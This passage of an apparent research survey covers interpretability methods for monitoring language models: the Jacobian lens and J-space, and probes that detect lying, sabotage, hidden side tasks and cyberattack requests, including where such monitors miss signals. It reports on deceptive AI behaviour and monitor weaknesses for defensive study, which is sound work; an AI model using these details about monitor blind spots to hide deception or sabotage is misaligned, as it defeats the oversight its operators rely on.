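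A common remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that cosine similarities matched human judgements of word similarity more closely after this step. Standardising also stops an L2 penalty from favouring coordinates that vary more. Without it, a coordinate that varies 20 times as much as another needs only a twentieth of the weight to affect the score equally, so its penalty is 400 times smaller. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which uses probes to detect made-up content, standardises for this reason. So does *D²-Monitor* (2026), a safety monitor for diffusion language models. Most earlier work trained probes on raw values, according to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026).

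Massive activations can make standardising less effective. Suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 across 99 ordinary tokens and a value of 1,000 at the first token. Its standard deviation over all 100 tokens is about 100, so standardising shrinks a difference of 1 between honest and deceptive text to 0.01. The probe would then need 100 times the weight to use that difference, which would increase the penalty 10,000-fold. This can be avoided by calculating the average and standard deviation only from the tokens the probe will score, excluding the first token.

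A vector's length seems to matter little for what probes can learn. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that probes trained on vectors scaled to length 1 were nearly as accurate as probes trained on the original vectors, while probes given only the length did little better than chance. It also reports that vector lengths vary much more across a prompt when the first few tokens are included, which is another reason to leave those tokens out.

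Retraining a model can break a probe even if the task and design stay the same. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a sparse autoencoder trained on one small transformer did worse than guessing the average when applied to the internal layers of versions trained from other random seeds. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of text, it explained about 98% of the variance. A probe might transfer the same way, but the differences between large language models may not be simple rotations.

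### Privileged directions that are not coordinates

Some researchers also use "privileged" for directions that don't lie along coordinate axes, such as those of J-space, which many components read. A single-author preprint from 2026 proposes another kind, found by removing the direction of the token the model is about to predict, then ranking the remaining directions by how much they vary across prompts. In ten instruction-tuned models, continually scrambling the few most variable directions changed the first token of the output 64% of the time. Scrambling the next group usually changed the text only after the first few tokens. These directions would rotate along with the stream, so the symmetry argument doesn't rule them out.

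## Directions that many components read

Unlike residual sinks, some directions make up a small share of the stream, but many later components read them, and changing them often changes the model's answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found such directions in Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a given word, now or later, and found that the model also uses many of them to work out answers in which the word never appears.

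If a model keeps its intermediate conclusions in one format that many components share, a monitor could read them without a separate probe for each topic. But the team picked these directions by their effect on the model's words, so some of the apparent sharing may come from that selection method.

### The Jacobian lens

If someone nudges the stream vector slightly at one layer and position, later layers pass the change on. The final stream vector then shifts at that position and at later ones. For a very small nudge, the shift is a linear function of the nudge, and the matrix of this function is the Jacobian. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses its average:

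J = average of ∂h′(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the stream vector at position t in the chosen layer, and h′(t′) is the final stream vector at position t′, which is t or later. The average runs over both positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, and gives one matrix per layer. The model's own normalisation and its unembedding matrix U then turn the result into scores for every token in the vocabulary:

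scores = U norm(Jh)

Each row of the product UJ, called a J-lens vector, is a direction in the stream that corresponds to one token. Apart from normalisation, the score for "spider" is the dot product of the stream with the J-lens vector for "spider". Each J-lens vector is therefore a linear probe that needs no labelled examples.

Averaging across contexts separates a direction's general tendency from its effect in one context. Suppose a nudge along a direction raises the later score for "basketball" by 0.9 in a sports article, 0.5 in a biography and 0.1 in a recipe, and changes the score for "the" by 0.8, −0.7 and −0.1. The average effects are 0.5 and 0, so the lens links the direction to "basketball" and not to "the", although the nudge affected both words about equally in the sports article.

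### Two older lenses

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer, which amounts to replacing J with the identity matrix. It works if a direction means the same thing at every layer, which is roughly true only near the top. The tuned lens trains a linear map and a constant for each layer so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

The three lenses give different readings on a question whose answer, "red", depends on the intermediate step "Mars". The J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments such as "vah" lower down. The tuned lens shows "red" from about 38% of the way up, and "Mars" never reaches the top of its list. The tuned lens predicts the output best and the J-lens worst, but this matters less for a monitor, which will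 have the output anyway.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three responses to the work that Anthropic invited and published. In one of them, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains why the tuned lens skips steps. It is trained to predict the final vector, so it includes whatever the later layers are likely to compute. The Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off further processing, so it stays closer to what the stream contains now.

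Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked the concept higher than the other lenses did on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. It beat both older lenses even when averaged over as few as 10 passages. Most of its lead comes from counting later tokens. Nanda points out that versions that counted only the next token did only slightly better than the logit lens on these tests.

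### Why the J-space is not a subspace

The J-space is the set of points that can be written as a sum of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with non-negative weights. It is not defined as the linear subspace the vectors span because a vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, and the J-lens vectors together typically span the whole stream.

Suppose the limit is one vector, and three tokens have the J-lens vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The J-space is then three rays from the origin. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), but neither their sum, (1, 1), nor (−1, 0). A linear subspace that contained the first two would have to contain the other two as well. With a limit of 25, the J-space consists of 25-dimensional cones, one for each choice of 25 tokens.

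The J-space component of any stream vector is the point in the J-space nearest to it. For (1, 1) that point is (0.84, 1.12), and the remainder is (0.16, −0.12). No fixed linear map can split every vector this way, because the relevant cone depends on the vector. The J-space is therefore a way of picking out some of the stream's content, which shares its coordinates with everything else in the stream, rather than a separate channel with its own coordinates.

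### How much it holds

The J-lens gives readable words in only part of the network. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, with depth scaled from 0 to 100, its output is mostly noise below layer 38. Above about layer 92, it shows the token the model is about to produce.

An experiment that measured the stream without the lens also found a change near layer 38. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]", it replaced the embedding of the country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, then measured where the stream vector lay between its values for the two unmixed names. In early layers, the vector moved smoothly as the mixture changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country's value, then switched abruptly to the other's. So the boundary seems to reflect a real change in the model's processing, though early layers could still hold content that the lens fails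 to read.

To estimate capacity, the team rebuilt stream vectors from J-lens vectors, adding more until the next one helped no more than a random direction would. Between layers 38 and 92, the median number of J-lens vectors used was about 25. After subtracting the variance that a random set of the same size explained, the team found that these vectors explained at most 10% of the stream's variance. The subtraction matters because any large set of directions contains some that fit by chance. The best 25 of 100,000 random directions would explain roughly 9% of a random vector in 4,096 dimensions.

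Many of the 25 vectors belong to the same idea. After the model had read only the word "shark", the J-lens also showed "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean". To count ideas, the team gave the model lists of 80 words and checked which ones the lens ranked in its top 25 at each comma. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read appeared somewhere between layers 38 and 92, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words shared a category, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read only the first few. When the category changed, the old category's words disappeared within a few items.

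The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory that the Anthropic paper's title refers to, argue in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that redundant tokens inflate the figure of 25. They suggest that the J-space may hold something closer to a single context than dozens of separate items. In another invited response, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long argue that the figure may be too low, because the lens would not count any concepts the model holds that have no token.

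Some kinds of content crowd out others. The team told the model to concentrate on two things while copying an unrelated sentence. When both were concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, they appeared at the same tokens about as often as expected by chance. When one was a concept and the other was the answer to a sum, they appeared together 9% of the time, against 29% expected by chance, and the answer reached the J-lens's top five in 72% of trials instead of 95%.

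### A small part with a large effect

To find out what the model does with these directions, the team exchanged one concept for another:

h becomes h + V(c′ − c)

V contains the J-lens vectors of the two concepts, c holds their weights in the stream vector h, and c′ holds the same two weights in reverse order. The part of h perpendicular to both J-lens vectors does not change.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

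Other directions might work equally well, so the team also measured each concept without the lens, by averaging stream vectors from prompts about the concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. They then split the resulting vector into its J-space component and the remainder, and repeated the exchange with each part. The J-space component held 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance in one task, where the model thought of an item, such as a sport, and named it, and 10 to 15% in the other, where the model answered two-step questions.

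| What the team exchanged | Naming: new item enters the model's top five | Two-step: new answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-lens weights held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The result for naming follows largely from the definition. Fitting the J-space component leaves a remainder perpendicular to the J-lens vectors used, just as (0.16, −0.12) is perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8). If the vector for "soccer" is among them, small changes along the remainder have no average effect on the score for "soccer", so it would be surprising if the remainder often made the model say "soccer". The small share of variance is also unsurprising, since most directions in a large space have little to do with any one word.

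The two-step result is less predictable because the vector for "ant" comes from its effect on saying "ant", yet it changed the answer to "6". The vector might still contain a trace of "6". However, exchanging the intermediate concepts (here, the animals) took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answers directly, which suggests that the model reads the animal first and computes the number from it.

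In 28% of the two-step trials, the remainder alone changed the answer. Holding the concept's J-lens weights fixed removed most of this effect, so later layers probably rebuild the concept and write it along J-lens directions. A concept can therefore be present and usable in the stream before a J-lens can detect it.

### Many readers for one message

If a J-lens vector works as a shared message, components that compute different things should all be able to read it. The team swapped the J-lens vector for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model answered with China's each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the team doubled its strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with numbers.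 It tended to fail where the original word's J-lens vector was weakly active. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the number tokens.

The team then looked for signs of sharing in the weights. They fed single directions into the next MLP layer and measured the length of its output. J-lens vectors produced outputs up to about 10 times as long as random directions did, while directions that individual neurons write produced outputs about as long as random ones. In the middle layers, 60 to 65% of neurons matched some J-lens vector more closely than any direction in an equally large sample of neuron weights from neighbouring layers. In earlier layers the share was about 15%. Attention heads showed the same preference, as measured by a score closely related to the coupling coefficient. The preference was stronger for the values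 that heads move than for the queries and keys that direct the movement.

Butlin and colleagues object that the broad influence may come from how the directions were selected, since a lens that selects directions by their effect on the output should also favor those with large effects inside the model. A small example shows how large this selection effect can be. Suppose the later layers amplify one direction 10-fold and leave 99 others unchanged. A random vector of length 1 comes out with a length of about 1.4. Now take a random direction in the output, which has no meaning, trace it back through the same layers as the J-lens does for a word, and rescale it to length 1. Sent forward again, it comes out with a length of about 7.1, five times that of the random vector.

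The team searched for attention heads that relay the J-lens vectors, using rotated copies of the vectors as a control. The rotation keeps every angle between the vectors but changes the directions they occupy in the stream. No heads copied the rotated set nearly as strongly or as faithfully, so the arrangement of the vectors alone doesn't explain the result. But the rotation also turns the vectors away from whatever directions the model amplifies, so this control doesn't address the objection about selection. A better control would trace random output directions back through the same averaged Jacobian.

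Sparse autoencoders provide some evidence that depends less on the selection, because they find feature directions without using the lens. The team then sorted the features by how sharply each pointed to a few tokens, a measure that ignores the overall size of a feature's effect on the output. MLP layers amplified the sharpest 1% of features most, and in layers soon after 38 they amplified these features even more than the J-lens vectors. The features may therefore lie closer than the J-lens vectors to the directions that the model's components actually share.

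The clearest result comes from removing the relay heads, the 1% of heads in the middle layers that best combine strong and faithful copying of J-lens vectors. In one test, the team added a concept to the stream during the user's message and told the model that someone might have implanted a thought. The model named the concept in 54% of trials with all its heads and in 9% without the relay heads. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers did not lower the rate. Some heads have to carry a concept from the user's message to the answer, so relay heads, as defined, are likely to exist. The definition doesn't explain why carrying the concept depends mostly on so few heads, or why removing them changed the model's top prediction on ordinary text at only 5% of positions.

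### What survives without it

The team also removed J-space content wholesale. At each position, they found the 10 most active J-lens vectors and deleted the stream's component along each. They did this over a band of layers, using a wider band in the stronger versions. They kept the vectors for the intact model's 10 most likely next tokens, to avoid simply stopping the model from saying its answer.

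Even the heaviest version hardly affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, judging grammar, picking the odd one out or finding an answer in a given passage. Scores on two-step questions fell to near zero. Scores on translation, summarising, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions without multiple-choice options all fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Scores on school mathematics problems held up much better when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Written steps seem to replace some of what the J-space does, and a text monitor can read them without a lens.

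The team concludes that flexible reasoning needs the J-space and that routine processing does not. Two narrower experiments support this to different degrees. In the first, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the team swapped "Spanish" with "French" in the stream at the tokens of the question that followed. When asked for a well-known author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. However, the swap did not change the stream at the passage's own tokens, so attention heads could still read the language there.

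The second experiment used the character count that a model uses to decide where to break a line. While the model was continuing the text, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and a swap that would turn any count in the forties into one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Here the swap covered every position. The model had the count in both cases, since it broke the line correctly, but the count appeared in the J-lens only when the task required the model to name it or reason with it.

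The tasks that survive the ablation may instead depend on features that no single token names, which the ablation would not have removed. The experiments do not fully distinguish this explanation from routine processing. Under either explanation, a monitor that reads only the J-space would miss the features these tasks use, which could include features behind a bad behavior that training had made routine.

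### One shared store or many

Nanda gives a reason to expect shared directions. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball, Chicago and other facts together, before the later text determines which ones are needed. Many later components may need "basketball", and other players' names should lead to the same concept, so it is efficient to keep one direction for it. Outputting the word is one possible later use, which is why a lens based on words can find the direction. But if only one component reads what another writes, training doesn't push the pair towards the shared direction. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 small have such a private channel, which carries a position in a list that no word in the vocabulary represents.

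Butlin and colleagues accept that some representations in these models are available for both report and reasoning, but doubt that the evidence shows a single unified store. In a unified store, the existing contents would affect what can enter, and the same mechanisms would deliver all the contents. They find the evidence from relay heads suggestive but inconclusive because the copying scores are averages, so each head might carry only part of the J-space or copy it imperfectly.

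The difference affects how far we can trust a monitor's record. If the J-space were a single store, success at reading one kind of content would be evidence that the lens can read others. If it is a collection of directions that reach the components that read them by separate routes, each kind of content needs its own test. The gap between countries and numbers is a reason to run those tests.

### Concepts without a token

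The J-lens can show only concepts that a single token expresses. When a question depends on photosynthesis, the closest it gets is the fragment "phot". "Prompt injection" appears as two separate tokens, and a reader has to notice that they belong together. The readout also doesn't show how concepts relate. If it contains "user", "lie" and "money", a reader can't tell from it who is lying to whom.

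Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built a template lens to find a single direction for a whole word, however many tokens it has. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. They averaged the stream vectors at the last position, subtracted the average for the other words, and corrected for directions that vary a lot in any text. Swapping the directions for "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" changed the nationality the model gave for a composer from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the names' first tokens did not.

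The template lens performed about equally well on words of one to four tokens, while the J-lens got much worse as the words grew longer. But the template lens detects contexts that usually come before a word instead of measuring what a direction causes. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer too early.

### A test on an open model

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, so tests on open models matter. Nanda, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for the Chinese model Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 passages. They left out the first four tokens of each, where the stream vectors were unusually long. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the results are uneven:

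| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Exchanging the item the model names | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying text | Moderate success |
| Distinct bands of layers | Present but less clean, with four or five overlapping bands |
| Concepts behind multilingual prompts and typing errors | Replicated |
| Two-step questions | Exchanging the final answer always worked better than exchanging the intermediate concept |
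| Planned rhymes and multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

The result on two-step questions matters most because such questions gave the strongest evidence in Claude. If swapping "France" works less well than swapping "Paris", the model may not be reading the country first and then finding its capital. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy because they used pairs like France and Paris, which differ by a simple shift in direction. The failures with rhymes and arithmetic could come from a weaker model or from mistakes in the experiment. So far, the evidence that models use J-lens directions as intermediate steps is much stronger for Claude than for Qwen.

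Qwen has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, including one for "what does it mean". Nanda's group also found that these tokens appeared in the J-lens at the ends of ambiguous sentences, crossword clues and lines of verse, a pattern that Claude's English-heavy vocabulary might hide. Pushing the stream away from these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or keep up a rhyme. Deleting them had little effect, so it is unclear whether they help the model resolve an ambiguity or only accompany it.

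## How a probe reads the stream

The J-lens needs no labelled examples, but it can show only concepts that a single token can name. To detect something like "this answer is a lie", a monitor usually needs a probe that learns its direction from examples. What the probe finds depends on which stream vectors it reads and on how its builder chose the examples.

### What one vector can contain

In a standard transformer, the stream vectors of all positions at one layer together determine everything the higher layers will compute at those positions, because those layers have no other input. One position's vector is not enough to determine the later computation at that position, because attention heads in higher layers can also read from earlier positions.

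Even the full set of vectors at one layer doesn't contain everything that can affect the text the model has yet to write. When the model processes its next token, attention heads in lower layers read the lower-layer vectors of earlier positions. Those vectors may hold messages that some component erased before the layer the monitor reads.

A vector can also contain information that a particular probe can't extract. Liang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly, giving them more of the model's internals each time. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the AUROC was 0.922 with the meanings of sampled answers, 0.929 with token probabilities added, and 0.965 with stream vectors added. Adding the outputs of individual components lowered it to 0.960, even though the classifier had strictly more information. On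 MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, adding the stream vectors raised the AUROC by only 0.004.

### Present, readable and used

Suppose a model has answered a question and the user asks, "Did you answer accurately?" The reply is a lie if it is "Yes" after a false answer or "No" after a true one. If the stream has one direction for "the first answer was false" and another for "the reply is Yes", it contains the information needed to spot the lie.

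No linear probe can read the lie from those two directions, though. A linear score adds up a contribution from each feature, so the scores of the two lies must add up to the same total as those of the two honest replies, which means the lies can't both score above both honest replies. A linear probe can read the lie only after some component combines the two features and writes the result along a separate direction.

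A model may not use a property that a probe can read. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) used 8,000 names to train probes that predict people's birth years from the stream of Llama-2-7B. To test whether the model uses a probe's direction, they replaced one person's reading along that direction with a second person's. If the model uses the direction, it should then complete "was born in 19" with the second person's birth decade.

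| Direction | Birth-year variance explained in training data | Squared error in decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 93% | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 75% | 7.1 |
| Trained directly on the swaps | 31% | 6.4 |

An error of 13.7 is what the researchers got without any swap, so the most accurate probe had found a direction with no effect. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, found one that the model does use, at least in part. The reason lies in how each method sets its weights. If we describe the data by perpendicular directions whose readings are uncorrelated, the weight on each direction is

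w = c / (v + λ/n)

where c is the covariance of the reading with the target, v is the variance of the reading, λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Ordinary least squares has λ = 0.

Suppose the target has a variance of 1, and one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 0.8 with the target, so its least-squares weight is 0.2. Another direction has a variance of only 0.0001 and is unrelated to the target. With 8,000 examples, chance typically gives it a covariance of about 0.00011 with the target, and dividing by its variance produces a weight of 1.1. Setting λ/n to 0.1 hardly changes the first weight but cuts the second to 0.001.

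Testing on new examples doesn't always expose the problem. It did for Llama-2-7B, where the squared error of the least-squares probe rose from 0.05 to 0.38. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial process, the least-squares probe was about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on new data, and still had almost no effect when the researchers used it to steer the model. Emneby and colleagues chose λ by its effect in the interventions, so their result doesn't show that every penalty would work. Their theory covers only probes for continuous quantities, whereas most monitors sort examples into two classes.

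An intervention that has no effect can also mislead. If a model keeps the same information along many directions, deleting one may change nothing even if the model uses that direction. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly projected out the directions that probes for deceptive arguments had found, then looked for more. They found about 20 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in a 14-billion-parameter one.

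### Choosing examples, layers and tokens

Probe training starts with contrasting examples, ideally pairs that differ only in the property of interest. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that subtracting one member of a pair from the other cancels what they share.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) builds much of its training data from follow-up questions like the one above, with all four combinations of a true or false first answer and an honest or deceptive reply, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the word "Yes" or a false first answer. For probes meant to detect dishonesty, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) keeps only questions the model can answer correctly under neutral conditions, since a model that doesn't know the answer may be wrong without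 lying.

The builder must then choose which token and layer to read. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B a few statements labelled true or false, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" for the model to label. They replaced one stream vector at a time with the matching vector from the same prompt about Toronto, which makes the statement true. The replacements that shifted the model's label fell into three groups, located at the city's name, the end of the statement, and the last token of the prompt. The group at the end of the statement probably encodes whether the model judges the whole statement to be true, so they trained their probes on the layer 15 vector at the statement's full stop.

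Probes commonly read from the middle layers. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that truth probes were most accurate there in every model and dataset it tested. Hollinsworth and colleagues read six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way up the model.

Standardising the vectors before fitting keeps outlier coordinates from distorting the penalty. When they train linear probes, Hollinsworth and colleagues instead divide all of a layer's vectors by one number, their typical length.

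### Two ways to choose the direction

The simplest probe direction is the difference of means, which is the average vector of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones. It has no settings to tune. Logistic regression computes a score s = w·x + b for each example's vector x and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. Because the result depends on that penalty, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) leaves a logistic probe out of its main evaluation.

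The two methods can disagree even on clean data. Suppose lying adds (1, 0) to a two-dimensional stream and talk of fraud adds (1.2, 1.6). If the training set covers all four combinations equally, the difference of means is (1, 0), the same vector that lying adds. Without a penalty, logistic regression tends towards the direction with the widest gap between the classes, which here is (1, −0.75). The last column shows a probe trained only on honest conversations about other topics and lies about fraud.

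| Conversation | Stream | Difference of means (1, 0) | Logistic regression (1, −0.75) | Confounded probe (2.2, 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, other topic | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, about fraud | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Lie, other topic | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Lie, about fraud | (2.2, 1.6) | 2.2 | 1 | 7.4 |

The difference-of-means probe scores an honest conversation about fraud higher than a lie about something else, so no threshold separates lies from honest conversations. Logistic regression separates them perfectly because it cancels the fraud content, as the earlier "cat" probe cancelled "happy". Its direction detects lies better, even though it is 37 degrees from the direction the model writes to the stream when it lies.

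Brain researchers have the same problem with decoders. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* describes decoders that put weight on sources with no relevant signal because this cancels correlated noise. It corrects for this by multiplying the weights by the covariance of the recordings. In the example above, the same step turns (1, −0.75) back into a multiple of (1, 0).

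The confounded probe fails because lying and fraud always occur together in its training data, so both methods give the direction (2.2, 1.6). More data of the same kind would not help. With a threshold of 3.7, halfway between its two training cases, the probe flags honest talk of fraud and misses lies about anything else.

Marks and Tegmark encountered a confound of this type. Among statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", true ones are also more probable as text. Inserting "not" reverses this, because a model still expects "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", so the false statement is more probable. Probes trained on both forms generalised better than probes trained on only one.

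"The Geometry of Truth" also tested which direction the model uses. It shifted the stream along each probe's direction, far enough that the probe would score an average false statement the same as an average true one. An effect of 1 means the shift makes the model label false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones. With probes trained on statements about cities and tested on Spanish vocabulary, the effect in LLaMA-2-13B was 0.77 for the difference of means and 0.13 for logistic regression, although the two classified about equally well. In LLaMA-2-70B, the effects were 0.58 and 0.55.

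Part of the gap in the smaller model may come from the size of the shift. Under this rule, the shift along the logistic direction is the projection of the difference of means onto that direction, so it can never be longer than the difference of means itself. A strong effect also doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. A difference-of-means direction trained to separate likely from unlikely text had an effect of 0.70 in the smaller model, but it did worse than chance at recognising truth on some datasets.

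### From token scores to a decision

Most probes give a score at every token, and the monitor has to combine these scores. Averaging can hide a brief signal. A 100-token attack that scores 10 points above the rest of a 900,000-token prompt raises the average by only about 0.001. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in a million crosses the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance.

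Kramár, Engels and colleagues measured both failures in probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They trained all but one of the probes below only on short prompts. The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets.

| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
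| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.0% |

Taking the highest average over short windows worked nearly as well as training on long prompts, which made training 22 times as expensive. The probe's design mattered much more than the random seed. With a typical seed, the best design's error was 3.9 percentage points lower than the averaged linear probe's, whereas picking the best of 100 seeds typically lowered it by 0.3 points.

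A monitor that acts while the model is still writing needs a different training method, because the labels apply to whole conversations. If a harmful and a harmless conversation begin with the same harmless paragraph, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm there. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) average the scores over 16 tokens and weight each position's training loss by the exponential of its averaged score. A position that scores 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. A low score on the harmless opening therefore adds little to the loss, even if the conversation later becomes harmful, while a confident false alarm adds a lot.

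The last step is to set the threshold. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, because attacks are very rare in real traffic. A small change in the permitted false-positive rate can greatly change how many cases a probe catches. A probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting falsification by AI agents. It caught 56.8% of cases at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%.

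### Asking a follow-up question

Reading the stream at a fixed position works only if the relevant content is there. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore append a question to the transcript, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and supply the reply themselves, "Yes." in one run and "No." in another. They read the stream at the reply in each run. The contrast score is the probe's score for the reply a lying model would give, minus its score for the other reply.

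The subtraction removes whatever the transcript adds to both scores. Suppose the probe gives 0.6 for "Yes." and 0.9 for "No." after an honest conversation about fraud, and 0.5 and 0.1 after a lie about cooking. The honest conversation looks more suspicious on the "Yes." score alone. Subtracting the "No." score gives −0.3 for the honest conversation and 0.4 for the lie, so the lie correctly ranks as more suspicious.

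A question can help because attention heads at the reply compute their queries from a stream that now includes it. They can then attend to the earlier tokens that bear on the question and copy that content forward. Later layers can compare the content with "Yes" or "No" and write a single verdict, which a linear probe can read. Nobody has traced these steps in the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, but the method does depend on how well a model handles the question. In tests on agents with a hidden side task, changing the question moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 in a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, and by at most 0.06 in Qwen models with 9 billion or more.

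The wording of the question also mattered in long transcripts. After long sessions of computer administration, vaguer questions led to false alarms, so the researchers asked specifically about "a hidden side task". The monitor is therefore less open-ended than it seems, because its designer must guess what the model might be hiding.

A probe should also beat the self-report baseline, a simpler method that uses the same question. The baseline subtracts the model's log-probability of the reply that denies a lie from its log-probability of the reply that admits one. If the baseline works as well as the probe, the probe has found little beyond what the model's output would reveal.

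### Reading more than one vector

An attention probe learns which tokens to read. It is a small attention head with a fixed query, and its score is

score = Σ αₜ (v·xₜ)

where xₜ is the stream vector at token t, v is a learned direction, and the weights αₜ add up to 1 and are larger where xₜ matches the learned query. It can find a signal that appears at a different token in each transcript, which a probe at a fixed position would miss.

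Joining the vectors from several layers into one long vector lets a linear probe compare layers. If the probe puts weight a on layer 20 and −a on layer 10, its score equals what the layers in between wrote along a. The probe can also detect a message that one component writes and another later erases, as long as it reads a layer between the write and the erasure. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of recorded attacks, and that probes on fewer layers consistently did worse.

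Covariance pooling detects features that appear together. Suppose two features have the values (1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0) over four tokens in one transcript, and (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) in another. Both features average ½ in both transcripts, but their covariance is ¼ in the first and −¼ in the second. Hollinsworth and colleagues' version joins the vectors from six layers at each token, reduces the result to 64 numbers, and gives a linear classifier features computed from their average and covariance. Shuffling the tokens' vectors would not change the classifier's score, so the score can't show which feature came first.

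The axial probe is a small transformer that reads six layers of the residual stream. Each of its four blocks attends first across tokens and then across layers, so the probe can relate a feature at one token and layer to a feature elsewhere. For 1,000 tokens and six layers, this takes about 6 million comparisons per block, while comparing every vector with every other would take 36 million.

These probes still read only the final user message and the reply. When that message is a follow-up question, they depend on the model's own attention heads to copy earlier content into the positions they read. Their advantage varies by model. For detecting sabotage by Kimi K3, both wide probes reached an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.89 for linear probes averaged over layers. But on other large models, all four designs that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested scored within 0.05 of one another.

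Wider probes are harder to interpret. For Qwen3.5-397B, the axial probe has 7.3 million parameters, while the six linear probes together have about 25,000. A probe that large can itself combine "the first answer was false" with "the reply is Yes", so its success doesn't show that the model combined them. This matters little for detecting known kinds of lie, but a combination the probe learned may fail in new settings where one the model computed would still work.

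### Cost and use in production

A probe adds almost no computation because it reads activations that the model has already produced. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Follow-up questions require more computation because the model must process the added text.

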